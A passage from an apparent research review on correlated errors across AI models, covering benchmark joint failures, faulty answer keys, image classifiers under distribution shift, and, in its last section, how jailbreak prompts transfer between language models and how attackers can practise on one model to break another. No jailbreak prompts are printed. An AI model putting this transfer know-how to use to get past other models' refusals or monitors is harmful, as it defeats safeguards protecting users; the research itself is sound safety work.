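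Chen's data follow this pattern, though the gap grows much more slowly than in the invented example. In random subsets of the 67 models, it grew from nothing for two models to about 2.5-fold for the full pool. On the harder mathematics problems the gap was 8.3-fold, but Chen attributes most of the difference to a lower fitted correlation there, and at equal correlation the gap would be 3.3-fold. He concludes that the errors have a common-mode component, meaning a share of questions that every model would get wrong, however large the pool. The results are consistent with that, but a pool of 67 cannot establish it, because a question that 99% of models get wrong would still be missed by all 67 about half the time.

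### The same questions without answer options

The share of questions that every model got wrong fell to almost zero on multiple-choice questions. Chen tested 52 models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. At least one model was right on each of the 130 questions that all 52 answered. He then removed the options and asked 18 models to write their own answers, which a panel of five language models graded. All 18 failed the same 10 of the 79 questions with complete results, a rate of 12.7% (interval 6.2% to 22.0%). When those 79 questions were multiple choice, at least one model had answered each of them correctly. Automatic graders are not fully reliable, and the number of questions that all 18 models failed ranges from 3 to 19 depending on how many of the five graders must accept an answer.

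Guessing explains much of the difference. If no model knows the answer to a question and each picks one of the four options at random, a single model is wrong with probability 3/4, and 52 independent guessers are all wrong with probability 0.75⁵², or about 3 in 10 million. At least one model will therefore almost certainly guess correctly, which makes it look as if that model could answer the question.

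Many language models choose the same wrong options, so their errors are not independent. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, found that twelve models all missed 107 of 3,076 multiple-choice medical questions, or 3.5%. If all twelve had guessed at random on every question, they would all have missed only about 85. The models answered most questions correctly, so the 107 shared misses must come mainly from wrong options that attracted all of them, or from faults in the questions.

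Chen's comparison also changed the pool of models. Only 11 models took part in both versions, and a pool of 52 is more likely to include a right answer than a pool of 18. The paper doesn't give the all-wrong rate for the 11 shared models, but their average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%, and the best model's fell from 91% to 77%, so the questions became harder to answer as well as harder to guess. Average accuracy fell even further, from 82.3% to 50.9%, when Nananukul and Kejriwal withheld the options from 2,576 of their questions.

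People who ask a model for a diagnosis or a legal opinion rarely give it four options that include the right answer. For these uses, the share of multiple-choice benchmark questions that every model gets wrong probably underestimates how often all the models would be wrong, and a share near zero is weak evidence that they don't have the same gaps in their knowledge.

### Faulty answer keys

Some questions that every model gets wrong may have a wrong answer key, which causes correct answers to be marked wrong. When models write their own answers, incorrect ones are also unlikely to match the key's particular mistake, so every model is usually marked wrong. When there are four options to choose from, a weak model can match the wrong key by luck. Wrong keys can therefore also produce the difference between formats that Chen observed.

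Chen reports no check of the MATH or GPQA answer keys. He screened the programming problems, keeping only those whose accepted reference solution passed his own grader. All 18 models failed five of the 63 remaining problems, which is still 3.1 times the predicted rate (90% interval 1.5 to 6.2). This is the best evidence in the paper that joint failures are real, although it rests on only five problems.

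Even a small share of faulty answer keys can account for most of the questions that every model gets wrong. Suppose that every model is marked wrong on the 1% of a test's questions that have faulty keys, and that all the models also fail the same 2% of the sound questions. About a third of the questions that every model gets wrong are then faulty. If the models improve until they all fail only 0.2% of the sound questions, that share rises to more than 80%. The questions that all capable models miss are therefore the first place to look for mistakes in the test.

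Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, found faulty questions among the 160 that 37 models all missed on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with more than 12,000 questions. On seven of the 160, at least 36 of the models chose the same wrong option. Six of those seven had a wrong answer key or more than one correct option. Bradley considers such cases exceptional, and the models agreed much less on most of the other questions. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports a broader manual check, covering every model error on a group of benchmarks. It attributes most of the errors on most of these benchmarks to wrong labels or bad questions. On one benchmark, the share was 93%.

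Choosing questions because models fail on them makes mislabelling more common. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examines ImageNet-Hard, a set of images that earlier classifiers got wrong. In one audit of 5,089 images, two automated judges both considered 35.6% to be mislabelled.

The Colombian law benchmark gives a likely cause for each of its all-wrong questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, all 15 models missed 5 of the 305 multiple-choice questions:

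- Two had "both" or "none" as the correct option, and models tend to prefer a more concrete answer.
- One depended on a document that the models had not received.
- One was ambiguous.
- One concerned a point on which legal scholars disagree.

Only the first two are clearly model failures, even though three legal specialists had reviewed the questions and 93% of the benchmark's items had been edited at least once.

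Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for faulty answer keys using the answers of 114 models to 20,986 questions. More capable models do better on sound questions but worse on mislabelled ones, where they are more likely to give the right answer and have the key reject it. Land and Bikel flagged 874 questions with this reversed pattern. A language model that reviewed the answers judged 81% of the flagged questions mislabelled or without a single best answer, compared with 3% of the others. The same pattern appears if stronger models all give the same plausible wrong answer, as Land and Bikel acknowledge, so someone still has to read the flagged questions.

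Land and Bikel's counts give a rough idea of how much faulty answer keys could explain on MATH-500. The copula predicts about 7 all-wrong problems there, so the excess is about 10. Land and Bikel flagged 21 of some 4,900 questions in a multiple-choice version of MATH, the larger set from which MATH-500 comes. They had already set aside at most 33 others, including any on which every model gave the same answer. Even if all 54 had faulty keys, they would make up 1.1% of the questions, or three or four in a sample of 330. Faulty keys could then explain part of the excess but probably not all of it. Grading errors might explain some of the rest, since a program can reject a correct answer written in an unexpected form. Chen found that one of his early graders had misjudged a model's accuracy by 26 percentage points, and he regraded everything.

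Faulty answer keys may also contribute to the trend that Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues reported. Suppose this time that 2% of the keys are wrong. They would account for about 5% of the recorded failures of a model that is truly wrong on 38% of questions, but half of those of a model that is truly wrong on 2%. Two very accurate models would then often be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer. Nobody has yet shown how much of the trend would remain if the keys were carefully corrected.

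### From one set of tasks to another

If some of the dependence belongs to the models themselves, a measurement on one kind of task should help to predict joint failures on another. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested this with 38 models. They first collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts, which have no correct answer. They then measured how different the models were with a file compressor. If two texts share patterns, compressing them together takes little more space than compressing one alone. With *C* for compressed length, the distance between texts *x* and *y* is

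(*C*(*xy*) − min(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))) / max(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))

This distance also depends on which characters the models use. Tieman and Markou therefore shuffled each text at random, measured the distances again, and removed the part of the original distance that could be predicted from the shuffled texts. The remaining distance reflects how a model orders its text.

They compared this measure with the models' errors on ten benchmarks. For each pair of models, they calculated how often both gave the same wrong answer in cases where at least one was wrong, correcting for wrong answers that most models choose. Pairs that wrote more differently on the open-ended prompts shared fewer errors on all ten benchmarks. The average rank correlation between difference in writing and shared errors, adjusted for accuracy and similarity of meaning, was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122). The corrected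 measure of shared errors was 0.167 among the least diverse pairs and 0.086 among the most diverse.

The result supports the view that differences between models persist when the task changes, but the correlation leaves most of the variation between pairs unexplained. The measure of shared errors counts only identical wrong answers, so it can understate how often models fail together. The result also depends heavily on how diversity is measured. Without the shuffling step, pairs with more distant texts shared slightly more errors, and differences in meaning alone predicted almost nothing. All ten benchmarks consist of questions with fixed answers, so the study shows that the measurement carries over from open-ended writing to exams, but not whether it carries over to inputs that few benchmarks cover.

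A pattern from widely used English-language exams recurs in the Colombian benchmark, which covers a specialised field in another language. When the researchers grouped the 15 models by how often they chose the same option, the groups matched ability more closely than vendor. Claude Opus 4.5 was closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5, as the trend with accuracy would suggest.

The share of multiple-choice questions that every model got wrong was low, at 1.6% (interval about 0.5% to 3.8%). The benchmark also has 737 questions with written answers, on which no model averaged more than 0.451 out of 1 for correctness, about half the best multiple-choice score. The paper doesn't report the share of these that every model got wrong, although written answers are much closer to what a lawyer would ask a model to produce.

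## Image classifiers moved to shifted data

Image classifiers provide a more direct test because researchers have run hundreds of networks on both ordinary images and images that differ in a known way, such as added fog or a new camera location. The results include the strongest evidence that dependence between models persists on unfamiliar inputs.

### Agreement on ordinary and shifted images

Miller and colleagues showed that, for many kinds of distribution shift, a model's accuracy on ordinary images almost fully predicts its accuracy on shifted ones. The models fall on a straight line when one accuracy is plotted against the other, a pattern the researchers called accuracy-on-the-line. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reported a similar line for agreement, the share of images on which two neural networks give the same answer, right or wrong.

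The lines fit best after a probit transform, which converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. A value of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2, so the transform stretches out differences near 100%. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten categories, and CIFAR-10.1 is a later collection of new photographs for the same categories. For the move from one to the other, the accuracy line is

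Φ⁻¹(accuracy on new images) = 0.842 × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on ordinary images) − 0.216

where Φ⁻¹ is the probit transform. A network that is right on 95% of ordinary images has a transformed accuracy of 1.645. The line turns this into 1.17, which is an accuracy of 88%. The agreement line has nearly the same slope and intercept (0.857 and −0.205), so a pair that agrees on 95% of ordinary images should agree on about 89% of the new ones.

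Baek and colleagues used 50 networks for ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories, and at least 150 for each of seven other shifts. The networks included convolutional networks, which combine small local patterns in an image, and vision transformers, which compare patches from across the image. In the table, R² is the share of variation that a straight line explains.

| Shifted images | Slope, accuracy | Slope, agreement | R², accuracy | R², agreement |
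|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 (new photographs) | 0.842 | 0.857 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10.2 (new photographs) | 0.768 | 0.839 | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| ImageNetV2 (new photographs) | 0.946 | 0.972 | 0.997 | 0.993 |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 0.834 | 0.870 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 with snow | 0.762 | 0.766 | 0.974 | 0.974 |
| fMoW (satellite images) | 0.952 | 0.954 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| Camelyon17 (cancer tissue) | 0.373 | 0.381 | 0.263 | 0.226 |
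| iWildCam (wildlife cameras) | 0.700 | 0.411 | 0.738 | 0.424 |

On six of the eight shifts, agreement on ordinary images explains at least 97% of the variation in agreement on shifted ones. The slopes for accuracy and agreement differ by more than chance on only one of those six, CIFAR-10.2. The two lines match only for neural networks. Agreement between other classifiers, such as random forests, often follows a straight line too, but not the same line as their accuracy.

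The pattern fails on Camelyon17, where the shifted tissue images come from a different laboratory, and on iWildCam, where the shifted photographs come from new camera locations. Agreement between networks on ordinary images explains only 23% of the variation in their agreement on shifted images for Camelyon17, and 42% for iWildCam. Accuracy on ordinary images is also a poor guide to accuracy on shifted images in both datasets. For example, networks with equal accuracy on ordinary Camelyon17 images differ widely in accuracy on the shifted ones.

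### From agreement to joint failure

Two networks also agree when both are right, so agreement alone does not reveal how often they fail together. If there are only two possible answers, accuracy supplies the missing information. Adding the two failure rates counts every joint failure twice and every disagreement once, because networks with two options disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong. Subtracting the disagreements and halving the result gives

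P(both wrong) = (1 + agreement − accuracy of A − accuracy of B) / 2

The next table applies this formula to three invented pairs of networks. Every network is 95% accurate on ordinary images and 80% accurate on shifted ones, and the pairs differ only in how often their two networks agree.

| Agreement | Both wrong | ρ | P(B wrong \| A wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% → 80% | 2.5% → 10% | 0.47 → 0.38 | 50% → 50% |
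| 92% → 73% | 1.0% → 6.3% | 0.16 → 0.14 | 20% → 32% |
| 95% → 95% | 2.5% → 17.5% | 0.47 → 0.84 | 50% → 88% |

The top row follows from the result of Baek and colleagues. If the same line relates ordinary to shifted values for both accuracy and agreement, a pair of networks whose agreement equals its accuracy on ordinary images will also have equal agreement and accuracy on shifted images. The second network is then correct on half of the images the first gets wrong in both settings, so dependence carries over in this sense. Joint failures still become four times as common because each network fails four times as often, though the line makes this increase easier to forecast.

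In the second row, the networks agree less often, and both accuracy and agreement follow a line with a slope of 1. The error correlation ρ barely changes, but the conditional failure rate rises from 20% to 32%. One measure of dependence can therefore stay nearly constant while another gets worse, even when accuracy and agreement follow the line exactly.

With more than two categories, two networks can both be wrong and still disagree, so the joint failure rate lies between the formula's value and twice that value, depending on how often the networks make the same mistake. In the CIFAR-10.1 example above, if the share of joint failures with identical answers stays constant, the joint failure rate rises by a factor of about 2.6, compared with 2.4 for each network's own failure rate. The formula is exact only for Camelyon17, which is the only one of the eight shifts with just two categories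 (tumour or no tumour) and also the one where the line fits worst.

Mania and Sra offer one theoretical explanation of accuracy-on-the-line, the pattern in which models' accuracy on the original data predicts their accuracy on shifted data. They assume that a weaker model is rarely right where a stronger one is wrong. If it were never right there, it would catch none of the stronger model's errors, and the joint failure rate would equal the stronger model's own failure rate.

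A developer can measure agreement on new images before anyone has labelled them. Baek and colleagues use it to estimate each network's accuracy on those images. Their average error was about 2 percentage points or less on most of the shifts with a good fit, and about 5 points on Camelyon17 and iWildCam. This is accurate enough to choose between networks but not to estimate rare joint failures. If the method overestimates both accuracies by 2 points, the formula gives a joint failure rate that is 2 points too low, so a true rate of 2.5% would be estimated as 0.5%.

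### Networks fine-tuned from one base model

Baek and colleagues mostly studied networks trained separately and at length. Developers now often start from a foundation model, a large network already trained on broad data, and fine-tune it briefly for their own task. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tests networks fine-tuned from the same foundation model, such as the image model CLIP or the language model GPT-2. The researchers varied one thing at a time: the random starting values of the final layer, the order of the training examples, or the choice of examples.

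The networks reliably produced matching lines only when they differed in the starting values of their final layer. When they differed only in the order or choice of training examples, accuracy fell more than agreement did on shifted data, so estimates of accuracy based on agreement were much worse. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the average relative error of these estimates was about 15% with different starting values and 36% to 37% with the other two methods.

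In the most extreme case, the bottom row of the last table, agreement does not fall, and the second network misses 88% of the first one's errors, up from 50%. On ordinary images this pair has the same accuracies, agreement and ρ as the pair in the top row, so no one could have told the two pairs apart using a benchmark of ordinary images. Knowing how developers built the networks would have helped, because brief fine-tuning may leave two networks with the same behaviour on inputs that the fine-tuning data did not cover.

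Networks built from several foundation models did better on language tasks. Their accuracy and agreement followed matching lines in both question answering and text classification, even though the foundation models were trained on different text. This supports choosing models with separate origins, but the evidence covers only average agreement on a few public datasets.

Later work has done more to extend the method than to explain why it works. *ODP-Bench* (2025) finds that agreement ranks models well by their accuracy on shifted images, with rank correlations of 0.926 on artistic renditions of ImageNet objects and 0.979 on RxRx1, a set of microscope images. An earlier theory required the models' stated confidence to match their accuracy, but the ranking was better on RxRx1, where confidence was much less reliable. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) points out that earlier studies, including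 Baek and colleagues', give no conditions under which separately trained models will agree.

### Error consistency

Researchers who compare machine vision with human vision measure shared errors directly. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency, which applies a standard statistic called Cohen's κ to the list of images that each observer gets right or wrong. The observed overlap is the share of images on which two observers are both right or both wrong, and κ corrects it for the overlap expected from accuracy alone, much as Goel and colleagues' measure does:

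κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

A κ of 0 means the errors are independent, and a κ of 1 means they fall on exactly the same images. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) shows that κ is a rescaled covariance, equal to 2(*j* − *ab*)/(*a* + *b* − 2*ab*), where *a* and *b* are the two failure rates and *j* is the joint failure rate. κ equals ρ when the two failure rates are equal and is closer to zero than ρ when they differ.

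Geirhos and colleagues tested sixteen convolutional networks and ten people on three kinds of altered image: line drawings, black silhouettes, and objects with the surface texture of something else, such as a cat with elephant skin. On all three, the networks' errors overlapped more with each other than people's errors did. The highest κ was 0.793, on line drawings, between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which differ in design and depth. They were right on only 24% and 20% of the drawings. A κ of 0.793 implies that both failed on about 74% of them, compared with 61% if their errors had been independent. When DenseNet-121 was wrong, ResNet-18 was also wrong about 98% of the time.

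These networks were all trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs, and the altered images removed or contradicted cues they relied on. Networks with very different designs failed on almost the same unfamiliar images, which fits the blind-spot view well. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that combining such networks might help less than one would hope.

### Shared errors or shared habits of response

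Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) argue in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* that these high values come partly from how the experiment turned each network's output into an answer. The networks assigned probabilities to 1,000 narrow ImageNet categories, and the experimenters averaged these within 16 broad ones. The averaging biased the answers heavily towards some broad categories, so the networks made many of the same mistakes regardless of how similarly they processed the images.

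Qian and colleagues replaced the averaging with a classifier trained for the task, and the very high values on line drawings fell. On a separate set of object images, where they used the same kind of classifier throughout, the average κ was 0.23 between networks, and κ was 0.22 between answers decoded from two monkeys' brain recordings.

This objection weakens the claim that different networks process images in nearly the same way. It matters less to people who use the networks, because a shared preference for one answer still makes the networks fail together. The objection also suggests that a better final step could remove some of the shared errors without retraining the rest of either network. The 2024 study of foundation models also found that the final layer had an unusually large effect on agreement, although it changed that layer in a different way.

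Other forms of training may make networks more alike. Qian and colleagues also compared nine networks trained to resist small, deliberate changes to an image. They correlated the networks' internal evidence for one category over another, which removes the effect of response bias. The correlation averaged 0.69 among these networks, despite their different architectures, and was much lower between them and ordinary networks. Training two networks in the same way to resist attack could therefore reduce the diversity between them.

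### When κ is hard to interpret

Low values of κ need as much care as high ones, because a large gap in accuracy limits how high κ can be. On the line drawings, one person was right 89% of the time and the network ResNet-50 only 14%, so κ could not have exceeded about 0.04 even if ResNet-50 had failed on every drawing the person got wrong. Part of the reported difference between human and machine errors therefore reflects the networks' low accuracy.

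A nearly perfect network has the same effect. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) prove in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that if one observer makes no errors, its κ with an imperfect observer is zero. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) notes that, on shifted images, a network's κ with people must therefore approach zero as its accuracy approaches 100%.

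Klein and colleagues also interpret κ, for two equally accurate observers, as the proportion of trials on which one would have to copy the other if it responded independently on the rest. In their simulations, the 95% confidence interval for κ is about 0.2 wide with 400 images, and wider for observers close to 0% or 100% accuracy. A fall from 0.47 to 0.38, like the one in the top row of the earlier table, would be hard to detect with 400 images. When they reanalysed earlier experiments, the difference between people and machines remained, but many of the differences between networks did not.

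Agreement between errors also depends on how severe the distortion is. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) graded 65 combinations of distortion and strength by how much they lowered human accuracy. For mild versions of some distortions, κ between people rose slightly even as accuracy fell, because people were failing on the same hard images. For the most extreme distortions, κ fell sharply because people were close to guessing. Two observers who guess independently among 16 categories have a κ of zero, but both are wrong 88% of the time.

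### Newer models and newer distortions

Fog, blur and similar corruptions are a weaker test of current models than of those from 2020 and 2022. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that models trained on images from across the web have already seen many such pictures. They designed six stranger distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph from small tiles of other photographs or covering most of it with stickers, and tested 58 models on them.

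The best network was right on 67.5% of the distorted images, compared with 55.2% for the best of 19 people. κ between networks and people stayed below about 0.45, although their accuracies were now close enough to allow higher values. Li and colleagues suggest that some networks recognised heavily covered objects from small pieces of background that people did not use. The study compared each network with people but did not report κ between networks, so it does not show whether current models still share as many errors with each other as those of 2020 did.

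More recent models may share more errors with people on some tasks. *More Accurate, Less Human*, a study of visual grouping, reports κ values of 0.54 to 0.59 between the strongest models and human observers, compared with an average of 0.489 between pairs of people. On such a task, a human reviewer's errors would be no more independent of the model's errors than of another person's.

### Equal benchmark scores, different results under shift

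Some models with equal benchmark scores perform very differently elsewhere, a problem known as underspecification. It arises because many models do equally well on the available data, which cannot determine which of them training will produce. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) notes that even changing the random seed, the number that sets the random choices made in training, can produce such differences. Earlier, D'Amour and colleagues recommended stress tests that go beyond a single score. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) lists three of them: testing subgroups separately, testing on shifted data, and changing one feature of an input to see whether the output changes when it should.

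Rosales and colleagues tested three image classifiers that scored between 74.8% and 75.9% on ImageNet. When they drew lines across the images, the scores fell to 21.8%, 35.0% and 51.1%. The first two networks have the same architecture but were trained differently, and the third has a different architecture.

The scores do not show which images each network got wrong, so such divergence is not evidence of independent errors. The weakest of these networks failed on 78.2% of the altered images and the strongest on 48.9%, so both failed on at least 27% of them and possibly as many as 49%. On ordinary images they could have failed together on at most 24.7%, so their joint failure rate rose, however different the two networks are.

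The LAION-C results include a more encouraging case. BEiT-v2 Large, a vision transformer, and ConvNeXt Base, a convolutional network, score 87.4% and 87.6% on ImageNet. When geometric shapes cover the image, BEiT-v2 is right only 11.8% of the time and ConvNeXt 50.4%. With stickers, BEiT-v2 is right 43.8% of the time and ConvNeXt 23.2%. If the networks' errors were independent within each distortion, both would fail on 43% of the two sets of images combined, slightly less than the 46% obtained by multiplying their average failure rates.

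This is the negative covariance that Littlewood and Miller's model allows, and it arose without anyone planting errors. But it depends on choosing those two distortions, because across all six the covariance between the two networks' failure rates is almost exactly zero. Each distortion also comes in five strengths, and the stronger ones generally make both networks fail more often, which adds positive dependence within each distortion.

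Rosales and colleagues tested whether combining different networks helps on corrupted images, using all 364 possible groups of three from 14 networks. With majority voting, most groups were less accurate than their best member, even on ordinary images. Averaging the networks' outputs worked better. On corrupted images, the members' average accuracy predicted the benefit of combining them better than their rate of disagreement did.

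In a separate experiment, three copies of one architecture were trained with a penalty for making similar predictions. The penalty did not make the group more resistant to corruption, but rewarding the accuracy of both the group and its individual members helped on three of the four corruptions. Networks can differ on ordinary images, where most predictions are easy, without differing on the images that later cause errors.

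### Which shifts preserve the pattern

The outcome does not seem to depend on whether a shift is natural or artificial. Baek and colleagues found good fits on fMoW, a real shift in satellite images, on RxRx1 microscope images, and on artificial fog and snow. Laboratory images do not always break the pattern either, since RxRx1 fits it even though, like Camelyon17, it involves differences between batches or laboratories.

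A more plausible explanation is that the line fails when a shift changes a cue that networks could use or ignore and still fit the training data. Laboratories stain and scan tissue differently, and each wildlife camera has its own background. Two networks might score equally well on familiar images even if only one relies on these details, and then score differently when the details change. Fog makes every cue harder to see, so it may affect networks more evenly. None of these studies tests this explanation directly, but it fits the failures on Camelyon17 and iWildCam and the opposite weaknesses of BEiT-v2 and ConvNeXt.

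Networks that share a base model can also keep agreeing as their accuracy falls, and networks trained on similar photographs can all depend on a cue that is missing from the shifted data. In both cases the shift increases the number of errors they share, even though the networks may have looked usefully different on the benchmark.

A developer can check for some of these problems by measuring how often several networks agree on unlabelled images from the new setting. If agreement on these images is no longer linearly related to agreement on the benchmark, the benchmark is a poor guide to accuracy in that setting. However, the check requires images from the new setting, and it measures only average agreement, which would barely change if the networks failed together on a rare kind of image.

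## Adversarial prompts tried on many language models

Two models that rarely fail together on average may still share a weakness on a few unusual inputs, and an attacker can look for those inputs. The average joint failure rate measures how often ordinary users should expect both models to fail, because they send whatever inputs their work produces. An attacker chooses the inputs, so the relevant measure is the highest joint failure rate on any input the attacker can find. A low average does not limit that rate.

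Suppose models A and B each always comply with 10,000 of a million possible harmful requests and always refuse the rest. Only the number of requests that both models comply with varies in the table.

| Requests that break both | Joint failure rate | Average tries, random requests | Average tries, requests known to break A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| 100 (independent errors) | 0.01% | 10,000 | 100 |
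| 6,000 | 0.6% | 167 | 1.7 |

In every row, an attacker who has found one such request can send it repeatedly and succeed each time, so the amount of dependence changes only how many tries it takes to find one. The last column, 1 / P(B fails | A fails), applies to an attacker who can practise on a copy of A.

Language models sample their answers, so a prompt may work on one attempt and not the next. This helps the attacker, who can try again. If two models each comply with a prompt half the time, both comply on a quarter of attempts, and an attacker who tries ten times has a 94% chance of getting both to comply on the same attempt at least once.

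The same problem arises for intrusion detectors, programs that watch a network for attacks. *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) applies the Littlewood–Miller formula to two detectors, with attacks in place of ordinary inputs. The averages in the formula then depend on how often attackers choose each attack, and they may use a weakness intensively once they discover it.

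Littlewood and Strigini therefore recommend measuring detectors separately on each category of attack. Within a category, the pair cannot miss more attacks than the better detector misses alone. If that detector misses 2% of one category and 5% of another, the pair misses at most 5% of attacks across the two, however attackers divide their efforts. But each figure is still an average, and an attacker can also look for the worst case within a category.

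A simulation in *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2021) produced a result much like the one in the table. Attackers needed fewer exploits to compromise a whole network when the weaknesses of its programs were more correlated. The correlation made no difference against an attacker who already had an exploit for every weakness.

### From images to jailbreaks

Researchers first noticed in image classifiers that attacks carry over from one neural network to another. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues reported that tiny changes to an image, chosen to fool one network, often fooled networks with a different design or different training images. Liu and colleagues later found that such images often made a second network give a wrong answer, but much less often the particular wrong answer the attacker wanted.

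The usual adversarial input for a language model is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to comply with a request its safety training should make it refuse. Commercial models differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell why two of them share a weakness. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) removed most of those differences by comparing 150 small models, each with one billion parameters.

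Chang and colleagues started from 25 data recipes, which are different selections of text for pretraining, the long first stage of training. For each recipe, they used three models pretrained separately with different random seeds. They gave each of these 75 models the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples. Every resulting model then answered each of 3,212 adversarial prompts 20 times. WildGuard, a language model trained to recognise refusals, classified the answers. A model's vulnerability to a prompt is the share of its coherent answers that WildGuard did not label as refusals.

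Chang and colleagues correlated these vulnerabilities across prompts for every pair of models. Two copies of one pretraining run correlated at 0.984 on average. Models from different runs on the same data correlated at 0.811, and models from different recipes at 0.779. Most of the drop in correlation therefore came from repeating pretraining, and also changing the data added little. The three correlations ranked in the same order in all 25 recipes.

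Chang and colleagues retrained one model twice from its original seed, with the same starting values and the same data in the same order, but this barely increased agreement. The two repeats and the original correlated at only 0.844 on average, because tiny differences in how the processors carry out arithmetic grow during training. Networks with different seeds can also diverge on shifted images, so jailbreaks are not unusual in this respect.

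The data recipe affected how often adversarial prompts worked on a model more than it affected which prompts worked. It accounted for about 49% of the variance in average vulnerability, compared with 32% for the pretraining run, though both estimates are very uncertain.

### Correcting for sampling noise

Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of a model's vulnerability. A prompt that truly works half the time will usually work in somewhere between 6 and 14 of 20 answers. Even two identical models would therefore not correlate at exactly 1. Chang and colleagues corrected for this in three steps:

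1. Estimate each model's vulnerabilities twice, once from its odd-numbered answers and once from its even-numbered ones, and correlate the two sets. Call the result *h*.
2. Convert *h* to the reliability of all 20 answers together, *R* = 2*h*/(1 + *h*).
3. Divide the observed correlation between two models by √(*R*_A · *R*_B).

On the main data recipe, which has twelve models because it received four rounds of safety training instead of two, *R* was about 0.945. Adjusting for *R* raised the correlation between copies of one run from an observed 0.930 to 0.984, and the correlation between different runs from 0.767 to 0.811.

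The corrected figures compare the models' underlying tendencies, so they are not values of the error correlation ρ, which compares single answers. The published averages for the twelve models also allow an estimate of ρ. Average vulnerability was about 0.49, and its variance across prompts was 0.122. If two models from different runs each answer once, both comply on about 0.49² + 0.767 × 0.122, or 33%, of the prompts, which gives a ρ of about 0.37. Two copies of one run both comply on about 35%, which gives a ρ of about 0.45. If errors were independent, both models would comply on about 24%.

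Using a model from a separate pretraining run lowers the joint failure rate by only about two percentage points. The conditional failure rate falls from 72% to 68%, so the second model would catch few additional failures.

### Adversarial, harmful and harmless prompts

Chang and colleagues also gave the models 1,240 plainly harmful requests and 1,774 benign ones. This is close to the experiment needed to decide between the two expectations about unusual inputs, since the same models faced different kinds of input. These are the averages for the twelve models on the main recipe:

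| Prompts | Share of answers that were not refusals | Correlation, copies of one run | Correlation, different runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 49% | 0.984 | 0.811 |
| Plainly harmful | 26% | 0.991 | 0.892 |
| Benign | 67% | 0.985 | 0.849 |

A refusal counts as a failure on benign prompts, but swapping failures and successes for both models doesn't change the correlation between them. Models from different runs were least alike on adversarial prompts, the opposite of what you would expect if they shared blind spots. The prompt types ranked in the same order when Chang and colleagues used a different judge, Qwen3Guard.

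Jailbreaks made joint failures more common, even though they made the models' weaknesses somewhat less alike, because each model failed much more often. The estimated joint failure rate for two models is 33% on adversarial prompts. On plainly harmful requests it is at most about 26%, since the joint rate cannot exceed either model's own failure rate.

These results are also only a partial test of the blind-spot view, because the models' safety training included many jailbreaks written by users. Chang and colleagues removed test prompts that overlapped with the training data, but the models had still been trained on other jailbreaks. Their failures might be more similar on a kind of attack that no safety data covers.

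The correlation also depends on the mix of prompts. Some of the adversarial prompts combine one of 300 harmful requests with one of 91 templates, which are reusable texts placed around a request. Some templates work against nearly every model, and nearly every model easily refuses some requests, so any two models will agree to some extent. Chang and colleagues estimated these two effects for each model and subtracted them. The correlation between different runs then fell to 0.42, while the correlation between copies of one run stayed at about 0.95. Much of the correlation between different runs therefore comes from a shared ranking of templates and requests by difficulty, which is consistent with the Eckhardt–Lee model. The same models would look less dependent on a test set whose templates were closer in strength.

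### What carries over from one model to another

Chang and colleagues took the tenth of prompts that most often broke one model and tried them on another model from a different run of the same recipe. The second model broke about 93% as often as the first. If the two models' weaknesses had been unrelated, the figure could have been as low as 53%, the average vulnerability over all prompts. To keep chance from inflating the first model's vulnerability, they chose the prompts using half of its answers and measured its vulnerability on the other half.

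However, the most effective of the 91 templates was the same for both models in only 27% of such pairs, compared with 67% for copies of one run. Random choice would give about 1%.

Both results can be true because the first concerns 322 prompts together and the second concerns only the best template. If several templates work well on both models, a small change can put a different one first without making any of them ineffective. But near-ties are only part of the explanation. When one template led another by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model, the order was reversed 25% of the time on a model from a different run, compared with 2% of the time for copies of one run.

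The 93% matters most to anyone hoping a second model will refuse what the first accepts, because an attacker who can practise on the first model can collect a batch of prompts that works almost as well on the second. The 27% means that testers who find and fix one model's worst weakness have probably not found the other's, so each model needs its own tests.

The worst prompts make two models fail together far more often than the average prompt does, and an attacker needs only one of them. When a prompt broke one model at least 90% of the time, it did the same to a model from a different run of the same recipe in 61% of cases, compared with 75% for copies of one run. If two models each comply with a prompt 90% of the time, both comply on 81% of attempts, and an attacker who tries twice has a 96% chance of succeeding against both at least once.

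The experiment tested only models answering requests directly. A model that reads another's answer and decides whether to raise an alarm has a different input and task, so its failures could overlap less.

### Larger models and different vendors

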